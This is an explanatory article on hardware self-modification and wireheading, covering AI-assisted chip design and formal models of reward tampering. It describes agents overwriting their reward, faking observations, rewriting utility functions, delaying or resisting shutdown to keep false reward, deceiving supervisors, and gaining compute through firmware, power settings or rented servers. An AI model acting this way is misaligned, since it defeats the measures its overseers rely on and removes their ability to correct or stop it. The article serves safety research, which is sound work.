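# Hardware self-modification and wireheading in self-improving AI

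## What counts as hardware self-modification, and what is wireheading?

Hardware self-modification is a change that an AI system makes, directly or through others, to the physical machinery that runs it or will run its successor. A successor is a later system that the AI builds, trains or copies itself into. Wireheading means raising one's own reward or score directly instead of achieving what the score should measure. The two overlap because an artificial agent's reward is a number computed and stored in hardware, so a system that can alter its own machinery may be able to alter that number as well.

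Both subjects belong to AI safety research, which studies how to keep capable AI systems doing what people want. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of the world it acts on, and has actuators as versatile as arms and fingers, can in principle modify itself. They expect designers would struggle to keep a highly intelligent agent from finding out how.

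### A robot, a camera and a counter

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it has observed. The standard model divides time into steps. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which is what it observes at that step. The agent's history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and its policy is the rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

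Suppose a warehouse wants a robot to put full boxes on a shelf. A camera watches the shelf, and a program counts the boxes in each image and adds that count to a running total in a memory cell. The robot's learning algorithm reads each addition as its reward, the number that scores its behaviour. A system that learns to collect as much reward as possible over time is a reinforcement-learning agent. The evaluator is everything that measures the behaviour and produces the reward: the camera and its cable, the counting program, the memory cell, and the processor that does the arithmetic. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "reward process" for nearly the same collection. It typically includes a program, usually running on a nearby computer, that turns information about the world into a number, and a way of gathering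 sensor data for that program. Sometimes it also includes a channel through which a user can update the program.

A utility function is the rule by which an agent ranks possible histories or outcomes, and it is more general than a reward. In the 2016 paper, it assigns each history a number u between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these numbers up over time, multiplying the one for step t by γ^(t−1). The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how strongly the agent prefers utility now to utility later. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which each percept consists of an observation and a reward, and u equals the latest reward. Other utility functions can take the agent's own actions into account, so a designer could rank a history in which the robot covered its camera below one in which it did not, even if the total in the memory cell were the same.

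The robot can raise its score without doing its job by acting at any of several points between the shelf and the processor. It might shelve empty cartons, which look the same as full ones on camera. The evaluator would then work exactly as its makers built it but reward the wrong thing. The robot might also tape a photograph of a full shelf over the camera lens. It might edit the counting program to return 1,000 for any image, or leave the program alone and overwrite the total in memory. Finally, it might alter the chip so that the circuit that adds the numbers gives too high a sum, which nobody could detect by reading the counting program.

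The borders between these places are not sharp. Taping a photograph to the lens is plainly interference with the sensor. Putting the same photograph on a stand a metre away is a little less clearly interference, and putting a life-size painted backdrop on the shelf looks more like a change to the world. As a rough guide, an action is more like interference when the thing the agent controls is much smaller than the thing the designer cares about, as a lens is compared with a warehouse. People can also be part of the evaluator. If a supervisor types in the score, the agent could raise it by deceiving or threatening the supervisor.

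### Goals, learning, code and hardware

Self-modification is any change an AI system makes to its own goals, weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts), code, memory or hardware. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, arranges these changes in a hierarchy, from hardware at the bottom, through learning and code, to the final goal at the top.

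Learning is the hardest of these to classify. Most narrow AI systems learn, so writers typically don't count learning as self-improvement, but Turchin points out that in a neural network, learning is nearly the same as changing the program. Under the definition Everitt and colleagues gave in 2016, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates of how good each action is from experience, does not modify its policy, because a single rule from histories to actions prescribes all those updates in advance. On this view, the warehouse robot is only learning when it gets better at lifting boxes, but it modifies itself when one of its actions replaces the rule it learns by.

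Some changes to code are routine. Compilers already optimise code, including their own, but the gain levels off at around 20 per cent. More drastically, a system might replace what Turchin calls its master algorithm, the main principle by which it processes information. A running program can crash if it overwrites the lines it is executing, so he expects a system to edit a copy of itself and start the copy, perhaps on another computer. The old version, the "parent", then has the same problem its designers had, because the new version, the "child", might not act as the parent intends.

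A system's goals can change without the system deciding to change them. Its subgoals change with every new plan. Its final goal could also change if the system makes an error when it re-encodes that goal in a new architecture. The system would then have no motive to correct the error, because it would already be pursuing the erroneous goal.

The formal model in the 2016 paper treats a change the same way however it comes about. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the policy or utility function for the next step. This description fits a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code. It also fits a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, so hardware self-modification can be accidental. The model leaves out computing speed, which is the usual reason for wanting better hardware.

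### Kinds of hardware change

The smallest hardware changes are to settings, such as a processor's clock speed or power limit. Many devices also run firmware, which is low-level software stored in the device itself, and many processors contain microcode, which translates instructions into steps for the circuits. An agent with the right permissions could change any of these without physically handling the machine. They are borderline cases between hardware and code, although Turchin lists microcode with the hardware levels. It makes sense to treat them as hardware because every program that runs on top of them depends on them, and changing them alters how those programs run without altering the programs' own code.

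A system can also add computing power by obtaining more memory or running on more machines in parallel. In 2018 Turchin estimated a gain of 100 to 1,000 times or more from this, depending on how large the system was to begin with and how well its work could be divided. He estimated a gain of only 2 to 5 times from faster processing on a single machine in the early stages, because processors were already close to the limits of design and cost. He presents all such figures as guesses, and they are most useful for ranking the options.

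Replacing parts is harder. His paper's example is the specialised accelerator, a chip built for one kind of calculation, such as the processors Google designed for neural networks. He estimates a further gain of 100 to 1,000 times, but to get such a chip an AI would need money, access to a chip factory and at least a month. A large order might also expose an AI that was trying to hide. The AI would have to act through people, which is why the definition of hardware self-modification includes changes made through others.

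Moving to other machines also counts as hardware self-modification, even though the old hardware is unchanged, because different physical machinery now runs the system. Unlike an upgrade in place, a move raises the question of whether the evaluator moves too. The warehouse robot's program could end up on a new computer that has no camera or counter, or on one where it can write its own counter.

Last, an AI might design chips for a successor and never run on them itself. Turchin expected an AI to gather knowledge about hardware and then build its own only at a late stage, when it was much smarter than all of humanity. This forecast can be tested against the part AI has since played in chip design. He also describes a slower loop that doesn't need such an advanced AI, in which a company uses its current computers and software to design the next ones, with people doing many of the steps. In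 that loop, it is hard to say how much of the modification is the AI's and how much is the people's. If engineers take a few suggestions from a model while designing the chip for the next model, the AI has modified its successor's hardware only to the extent that its suggestions shaped the result.

### Rats, fiction and the word "wireheading"

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University came upon the effect behind the term "wireheading". According to the neuroscience review *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in an open field where its brain had been electrically stimulated. The experimenters then gave the rat a device to trigger the current itself, and it worked energetically and persistently to do so. X-ray images suggested that the electrode tip was in or near the septal area, a region deep in the forebrain,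 but nobody definitively verified this.

The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. Larry Niven used it in a novella published in *Galaxy* magazine in January 1969 as *The Organleggers* and later retitled *Death by Ecstasy*. A detective finds an old crewmate dead in a locked apartment, apparently starved while a device plugged into his head stimulated the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven's stories refer to the rat experiments, and writers on AI later adopted both the word and the rat example.

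They also adopted a strong version of the rat findings. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that self-stimulation displaced all of the rat's interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to an early death. The neuroscience supports part of this. Rats will cross electrified grids to reach the lever, and according to *Dopamine and Beyond*, another review, they choose stimulation over food and water. But their behavior depends heavily on where the electrode is placed. In a 48-hour test by Olds, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, slowed sharply after four to eight hours. The reports of rats starving come from experiments that offered food and stimulation together for a limited time each day, so the animal gave up one to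 get the other. And when McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, let rats choose between stimulation and sugar pellets, the animals either clearly preferred the sugar or showed no preference. The story of the rat that presses until it dies therefore applies only to certain electrode sites and feeding schedules.

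*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the rat to a reinforcement-learning agent, and the comparison does not depend on the rat's death. The rat pushes a bar, which sends current down a wire to its reward centre. A reinforcement-learning agent can likewise act to raise the reward it observes if it has access to what Ring and Orseau called a delusion box, an imaginary device that alters the agent's own observations. Hibbard adds that the match is less exact for agents that do not work by reward signals. The cases also differ because the experimenters put the wire into the rat, whereas an AI might have to find or build its own. The machine does not need to feel pleasure, and Yampolskiy knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense.

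### Wireheading, reward tampering and reward hacking

Reward hacking, the broadest of the three terms, means scoring well through any flaw in how a task is scored, whether or not the agent interferes with the evaluator. Reward tampering is interference with the evaluator or the signal it sends. Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without changing it. They divide tampering into influencing the reward function and influencing the information that reaches it. Under their test for the first kind, an agent tampers if it breaks any condition that designers assume, often without saying so, will keep the reward program matching the one they intended. One such condition is that the agent will not touch the program's source code or the feedback that trains it. An agent that forges an update from its manufacturer tampers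 by this test, and so does one that blocks a genuine correction.

The table applies these terms to the warehouse robot, on the assumption that the counting program runs on the robot's own computer.

| What the robot does | Reward hacking | Reward tampering | Hardware self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves empty cartons | Yes | No | No |
| Tapes a photograph over the lens | Yes | Yes | No |
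| Edits the counting program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overwrites the total in memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alters the chip so that sums come out high | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a processor in order to plan faster | No | No | Yes |

"Wireheading" has no settled meaning. Yampolskiy uses it for triggering any reward system directly, and his human examples include counterfeiters and exam cheats. In machines, he also includes sensory illusions, which he calls "indirect wireheading". AISafety.info's introductory article *What is wireheading?* describes a counter in the agent's head that records how satisfied it is, and calls the agent wireheaded if the agent or anything else reaches in and raises the counter. In its most common and convenient use, wireheading means that an agent raises its own reward instead of doing its task. The usual technical name for most of this behavior is reward tampering.

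Researchers also disagree over whether wireheading is self-modification. Turchin classifies it as a change to the goal system. Everitt and colleagues (2016) use the word only for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment, and state that this "is not a form of self-modification". The disagreement is largely about where the agent ends and its environment begins. In their model, the reward comes from outside the agent as part of the percept, so an agent that corrupts it changes its environment, not itself. In a real robot, the memory cell that holds the reward may be a few centimetres from the processor that chooses the actions, and overwriting it changes the robot's own memory.

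Their theorems cover self-modification only in the narrower sense. They prove that agents that foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by their present utility function will not make harmful changes to themselves. For example, a chess-playing agent might be able to replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum score for every position. An agent of this type would refuse, because its later self would no longer try to win. But they add in a footnote that the theorem does not rule out the agent keeping its utility function and altering the chessboard program so that it gives high rewards for lost games.

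## How far can current AI systems change the hardware they run on?

As of October 2026, AI systems help engineers design chips, including chips that later AI systems will run on. They arrange circuits, rewrite some of them and write low-level code for the finished processors. In the best-documented cases, people chose the task and decided whether to accept the result. The new designs in those cases went into new machines, and the existing machines kept running unchanged.

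A chip begins as a specification of what it must do. Engineers then choose an architecture, meaning the units the chip contains and how data moves between them. They describe the circuits in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, usually in a language such as Verilog, and verify that this code meets the specification. Synthesis software turns the code into a network of logic gates, and the layout step gives every component and wire a position. At tape-out, the team sends the finished layout to a factory. The chips are then manufactured, the first samples are tested, and the chips are assembled into servers.

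### AlphaChip and the layout of Google's processors

AlphaChip, a reinforcement-learning system that Google researchers introduced in 2020, handles the layout step of chip design. It starts from a blank grid, places one component at a time and receives a reward at the end for the quality of the whole layout. Google uses it to design its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the accelerators that train and run its AI models. Before laying out a new TPU, AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier generations, such as memory controllers. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it does in hours what takes people weeks or months. Google reports that it has used AlphaChip's layouts in three successive TPU generations, that AlphaChip produced more of the floorplan each time, and that its layouts needed less wire than those of the company's own layout team.

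Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beats other methods. Critics questioned its performance in an invited paper at a 2023 conference. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the published method: they had skipped the pre-training, used a twentieth as many machines to collect experience, and stopped before training converged. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested the AlphaChip release both from scratch and with fine-tuning in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). They scored the layouts with a commercial tool that completes the wiring and reports power, performance and area. They call these measurements the "true reward" because AlphaChip itself trains on a quicker estimate. In their view, the method's scalability and pre-training still lack independent confirmation.

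The dispute is about how good AlphaChip's layouts are. For hardware self-modification, it matters more that Google says it manufactured chips from them, and that a new layout cannot alter a chip already in use. AlphaChip only arranges circuit blocks, so the chips mainly benefit other systems, such as the Gemini language models.

### AlphaEvolve's circuit and its faster code

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent announced in May 2025, uses those general-purpose Gemini models. A programmer gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores candidate code. The models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores each new version. Only the best correct versions go back into the pool that supplies the next round (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

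Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve agent rewrote the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, removing bits that the circuit did not need. The change had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly, and TPU designers validated it. The gain was modest, since synthesis software later in the design process found the same saving independently. The same verification would also expose the altered chip in the warehouse example, whose adder gave too high a sum, provided that the factory built the design people had checked.

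By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design the next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described a counterintuitive circuit that had gone directly into the silicon, and called this a case of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". He did not say how much the circuit saved, or whether it was the 2025 rewrite or a later one.

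AlphaEvolve's changes to code took effect sooner. A kernel is a small program that performs one heavy calculation on an accelerator. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made one Gemini kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for FlashAttention, a standard way of computing part of a language model, by up to 32.5 per cent.

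Another AlphaEvolve program, a rule for assigning jobs to computers, recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google had been using the rule for over a year when it announced AlphaEvolve, so in this case AI did affect machines already in service. Under the definitions used here, all of these are changes to code, which get more work out of the hardware without altering it. The kernel also comes close to self-improvement, because Gemini models power AlphaEvolve and faster training helps produce their successors.

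### The chips of 2026

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a chip for inference, which means running a trained model. When OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom unveiled it in June, they said OpenAI's models had accelerated parts of its design and optimisation. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI added that AI had shortened the verification loops and improved the arithmetic circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists the gains OpenAI claimed over human baselines: 56 per cent for one multiplier, 21 per cent for a block that computes dot products, and 10 per cent for an accumulator. Humans remained responsible for the architecture. Samples of the chip have run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark in the laboratory, so an OpenAI model has run on a chip that OpenAI models helped to design.

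It is unclear how much time the AI saved. OpenAI gives nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts whom OpenAI invited to test the chip, count about 16 months from the team's first hires. A new chip of this kind typically takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, but Broadcom works faster than its rivals because it reuses its circuit designs across customers.

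Two start-ups have given AI a larger share of the work, though neither had manufactured its chip when it made its claims. Architect Labs says that two human architects specified its Redwood accelerator and that AI then generated and verified the circuits and wrote the firmware. The process took under two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and its claimed efficiency advantage over an Nvidia product is based on a projection.

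Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor.io went from a 219-word specification to a complete processor layout in 12 hours. The company had tested the processor only in simulation. The processor's benchmark score suggests it is roughly as fast as an entry-level Intel chip from 2011.

The established makers of chip-design software now offer agents too. In September 2026, Synopsys introduced a platform with seven specialised agents. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, expects the platform to be generally available by the end of the year. Such agents can run a series of design tools, read the results and try again, but older, deterministic software still checks what they propose. Every published claim about their speed comes from the vendors or their customers, according to Tom's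 Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*.

### Where people remain in the process

The table combines these cases, so no single project has had all the AI help it lists.

| Step | What AI has done | What people and outside firms still do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | Explored some options, according to Architect Labs | Decide what the chip is for and how it works |
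| Circuit code | Rewrote single circuits for Google; wrote the code for Redwood | Set the targets and decide which designs to build |
| Verification | Ran tests and suggested fixes | Maintain the checking software and approve the result |
| Layout | Placed blocks for TPUs; produced Verkor's full layout | Set the constraints and release the design to the factory |
| Manufacture | Sped up simulations of chip printing for the company Substrate | Run the factory |
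| Testing of samples | Helped OpenAI's team get Jalapeño working | Qualify the chip for production |
| Servers and installation | No reported part in Jalapeño's case | Build the boards and racks and install them |

Manufacturing, testing and deployment take a long time even when the design goes quickly. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Jalapeño, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The chip must then pass validation and early testing before it is installed in servers built by Celestica, according to Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. If design work began in mid-2024 and took 16 months, as Shan and colleagues report, tape-out came in late 2025. OpenAI plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026. Faster design tools could do little to help during the year or so between tape-out and deployment, and any of several companies could stop the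 project.

### Settings, firmware and rented machines

An AI agent with enough permissions can quickly change its hardware without a new design or a factory. It could raise a processor's power limit almost instantly with one command. It could also install new firmware, which usually requires a restart. If it has an account and a means of payment, it could rent another server in minutes. Nobody has to approve each step unless the system is set up to require approval. The main obstacles are passwords, spending limits and, for firmware, the digital signatures that many devices require before they accept an update.

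FPGAs fall between the quick routes and the slow one. If an AI ran on an FPGA and could write to its configuration, it could replace its own circuits without waiting for a factory. Redwood is not an example, because the AI that designed it is a separate system. Circuits on an FPGA are slower and use more power than the same circuits in a purpose-built chip, which makes this route less appealing for large models.

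Turchin guessed that an AI could gain about as much from moving to specialised chips as from adding machines, but the large developers already use such chips. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt from Jalapeño than from Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at peak throughput. For an AI that already runs on accelerators, renting more of them is quicker than designing a new chip and, if the AI can pay, probably yields more.

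AI has contributed to chip design far earlier than the late stage at which Turchin expected an AI to build its own hardware. But humans have directed the work and run the factories, which matches the slower, company-run loop he described.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that recursive improvement would happen across the whole process of AI research and development. He was responding to a common picture in AI safety, in which a single agent rewrites itself, becomes more capable, and so becomes better at rewriting itself. In his account, AI research and development consists of many loosely connected tasks, including chip design. None of these tasks needs a system that can do everything, so developers can automate them one by one. As they do, better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI.

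Drexler then argues that a self-transforming agent would be harder to engineer and would perform no better. Putting all the research skills inside one agent does not make any of them simpler, and the agent would also need to be tightly integrated and able to act on its own. Developers can do better by pooling data from many copies of a system, building an improved version centrally, and testing it before release. He concludes that self-transforming agents are possible and potentially dangerous products of AI development, but that development does not need them.

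The hardware cases fit this account well. Google and OpenAI improved their chips through teams, suppliers and separate checking tools, and no AI in these projects redesigned the machine it was running on. The cases fit less well with his emphasis on separate systems for separate tasks. AlphaChip is a specialized system, but the newer work relies on general models that the companies also sell. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex with one such model, GPT-Astra, to get three open-weight models running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one of them, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. A company can therefore sell a general model and also use it to help build the next one.

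The companies' self-reported figures mostly cover selected circuits or pieces of code, so they don't show how much of that process AI has automated. No developer has compared a whole chip project with the same project done without AI.

Drexler's argument is also about what developers have reason to build, so it does not show that an agent working inside the process would not alter its own hardware if it had the access to do so. Researchers have already built coding agents that rewrite their own programs, even if development could proceed without them. The argument does matter for wording a restriction, because a ban on agents altering the machines they run on would not cover any of the chip design described here.

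## Why would an agent that maximises reward tamper with its own reward?

Whether an agent with access to its evaluator has a reason to change it depends on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent that always picks the action it expects to bring the most reward will interfere with its evaluator whenever it expects that to bring more reward than doing the task. Researchers have worked this out in detail for idealised agents, but they disagree about whether the systems that companies train choose their actions this way.

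### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, but it shows what a reward maximiser would do if it never made a planning mistake.

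In their model, a delusion box stands between the agent and the rest of the world. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a program that the box runs on the next observation before passing it to the agent. At first this program leaves observations unchanged. For the warehouse robot, the box could represent a photograph over the lens or an overwritten total in memory, since either changes what reaches the learning algorithm without changing the shelf.

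The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least P per step, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Honest work has an expected reward of at most P × r + (1 − P), even if it would earn the maximum reward when there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, the agent will start trying to use the box when it is about 71 per cent sure that the box exists, and possibly sooner.

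The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1, once only, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. It uses the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal and three to fake it. If it assigns probability P to the box existing, faking has an expected value of P/8, while reaching the goal has a value of 1/1,024. The agent therefore prefers faking if P is greater than 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent.

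The prediction-seeking agent earns utility for each input it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to output something easy to predict. This agent and the goal-seeking agent both have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify only its reward and still see everything else.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the delusion box alone. It prefers histories that it had considered improbable, because they rule out the most candidate environments, and observations that it wrote itself teach it nothing about the real environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may be the best suited to a general AI. However, such an agent would be little use in a warehouse, because it would shelve boxes only when shelving taught it something. Ring and Orseau also offer arguments rather than full proofs, and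 their argument for this agent covers a version that already knows its environment.

### From false reward to survival

Until now nothing could harm these agents, so they could use the box forever. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step where it still has its original code and 0 otherwise.

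They argue that, in a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent makes the same choices as the survival agent. The agent can run only its original code or that of a "simpleton", a program that repeats one action and sets the box to output zero. The box can also change the reward while letting the agent see the rest of the world. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 and receives it as long as its code stays intact, but the reward drops to 0 if something turns the agent into the simpleton. Its reward therefore matches the survival agent's at every step, so both agents rank all plans the same way. The reinforcement-learning agent then bases its choices on threats to its code rather than on the task.

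This result depends on the reward ending when the code changes. Suppose the warehouse robot had locked its total at the maximum in a memory cell that would keep sending that value even if the robot's planner broke. If the robot counted those later rewards, it would have reason to protect the memory cell and less reason to protect its own code. Ring and Orseau believe the result holds under reasonable circumstances but do not prove a general version. They are less sure about the goal-seeking agent, which might first look for a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then blind itself with the box.

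### An agent that replaces its utility function

An agent with a delusion box keeps its utility function and falsifies what goes into it. Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that can replace the utility function itself. Their hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It values an action a, taken after the history h, as

Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γV(h′)]

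Here h′ is the history after the action and the percept that follows it, E is the expected value, γ is the discount factor, and V(h′) is the value of continuing from h′ by the same rule. The function u_next is the utility function the agent has after acting. If the action installs a new utility function, that function already applies to the step in which the agent installed it.

By their Theorem 14, such an agent can do no better than to install a utility function that always returns 1. No utility function returns more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A policy that installs the always-1 function at every step reaches this maximum whatever else it does, because the new function scores every step from the present one onwards, and each step scores 1 before discounting, whatever the agent perceives. The result also holds for a hedonistic agent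 that foresees how the change will alter its later behaviour.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that makes its utility function return 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.6 a step by playing chess. Playing chess is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total discounted reward, and rewriting the utility function is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The hedonistic agent types the command and is then indifferent to which moves it makes. An agent that judged the plan by its current utility function would not type the command.

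An agent that scored 1 at every step by honest play would gain nothing by rewriting itself, so the theorem does not imply that every hedonistic agent will do so. The model also omits people who might undo the change. Suppose the designers switch the chess agent off n steps after it types the command, and it counts being off as 0. Typing the command is then worth 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 5.7 for eight steps and 6.1 for nine. The agent would play honestly if it expected the designers to act within eight steps, and it would gain from anything that delayed them. This is why Everitt and colleagues consider the worst outcome to be an agent that only wants to keep its false utility. They also allow for a milder outcome in which the agent does not care whether people shut it down, which could happen if the new function also returned 1 for being off.

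*Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 forum post by Heinisch, includes a forerunner of the hedonistic agent. This earlier agent maximises the utility it will experience at each step, as measured by the function it has at that step. Heinisch asks whether it would accept maximal utility forever in exchange for becoming a simpleton. It would accept only if the later gain outweighed the loss measured by its present utility function. With the chess numbers, the agent would lose at most 0.6 in the current step and gain 3.6 over all later ones, so it would accept. A larger immediate loss or a shorter future could reverse that choice.

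### Six places to interfere

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) identifies six parts that an agent might change. The paper presents the agent and its evaluator as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one part to another means that the first affects the second. Changing a part can raise the reward only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward. The table applies the six parts to the warehouse robot.

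| Part | How the robot could change it | When this could raise the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the number on its way to the learning algorithm | In all cases |
| Reward function | Make the counting program return the maximum for any image | In all cases |
| Observation | Replace the images with pictures of a full shelf | When the reward depends on observations |
| Observation function | Reprogram the camera so that every scene looks like a full shelf | When the reward depends on observations |
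| Belief | Write into its stored model of the world that the shelf is full | When the reward depends on beliefs |
| Rule for updating beliefs | Treat any image as evidence that the shelf is full | When the reward depends on beliefs |

If the robot were rewarded for believing that the shelf is full, it would no longer benefit from covering the camera, because covering the lens would not normally make it believe that. But the robot would then have two more things to tamper with.

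Simulations tested changes to the first four parts, using an agent that approximates AIXI on grids of 7 to 20 squares a side. In each simulation, stepping on a blue tile tampered with one part. In the reward-signal simulation, the tile replaced the reward with the largest feasible number, about 10¹⁶. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while those with less computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. The agents started with a map of almost the whole grid, so the simulations confirm how a planner uses a tampering option already in its model, but don't test whether a learning system would discover one.

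The same paper formally defines vulnerability to wireheading. A dualistic agent can affect only the state of the world, whereas a partially embedded agent can affect at least one of the parts in the table. Π_D(q) is the set of the dualistic agent's policies in an environment q, and Π_P(q) is the set of the partially embedded agent's policies. The embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q) in every "non-simple" environment, meaning one where neither set contains all possible policies. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets never overlap, which means it always wireheads.

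This definition has two weaknesses. If the sets contain every policy open to each agent, an agent counts as vulnerable just for having an extra option, even one it would never use. The paper's abstract suggests a more useful reading, which compares the policies the agents would choose. On either reading, the definition also counts some helpful changes as wireheading. A warehouse robot that repaired a fault in its own camera software would change its observation function and might count boxes better as a result. Majha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and know of no reliable way to tell agents that sometimes wirehead from agents that always do.

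### Can an agent tell the task from the signal?

The models above give the agent a utility function to maximise, but a learning agent in the real world has to work out what causes its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation could rule out the explanation that the sending of the reward itself is what matters, rather than the task its designers want the reward to stand for.

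Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly states how good the world is, which removes the problem of defining what people want. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the image, and an AI receives that number as its reward. The AI can form two models of where its reward comes from: a distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, both models fit all of the AI's past rewards equally well.

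The AI can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, because the reward is whatever the camera sends. This shows the AI that the distal model is wrong and that it can raise its reward without improving the world. The warehouse robot could learn the same thing from a photograph of a full shelf.

The argument applies to an advanced agent that plans over the long term in an unknown environment, and it rests on six assumptions. The first four imply that the agent would run this experiment.

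1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen argues that some difficult, valuable tasks require this because the agent must learn what to do as it goes along. Partial support comes from Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, who prove that any agent able to generalise to many-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. That model might still leave out the machinery that produces the reward.
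2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has himself designed an agent that does not meet this condition, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.
3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards the distal model. This is the most contestable of the four, and Cohen says that it probably fails for a chess-playing agent. A model that contains only a chessboard is far simpler than one that contains a planet, a computer and a program that scores games.
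4. The experiment is cheap. Cohen considers this very likely for an agent that can act freely in the world, though an agent whose only actions are chess moves would struggle to run any such test.

The other two assumptions concern whether the agent could then gain lasting control of its reward. One is that such control is possible.

Designers might try to correct the AI by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the AI could adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward equals what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. Repeating this correction in many forms might make the proximal model so complicated that the AI never considers it. Cohen does not claim to know whether this would work and would like other researchers to find out.

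Cohen expects an agent that adopted the proximal model to do much more than tape up a picture. If it did only that, or only edited the memory cell that holds the reward, people would notice and turn it off, which would end its reward. A long-term planner would therefore try to secure the camera against people and even comets, even if this reduced the risk of losing its reward only from one in a million to one in ten million. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he concludes that, given all six assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would cause everyone to die. This conclusion also requires that the agent place no limit on effort and value rewards far into the future. An agent that cared only about its next few rewards would have little reason to defend the camera, which is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness among their possible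 remedies.

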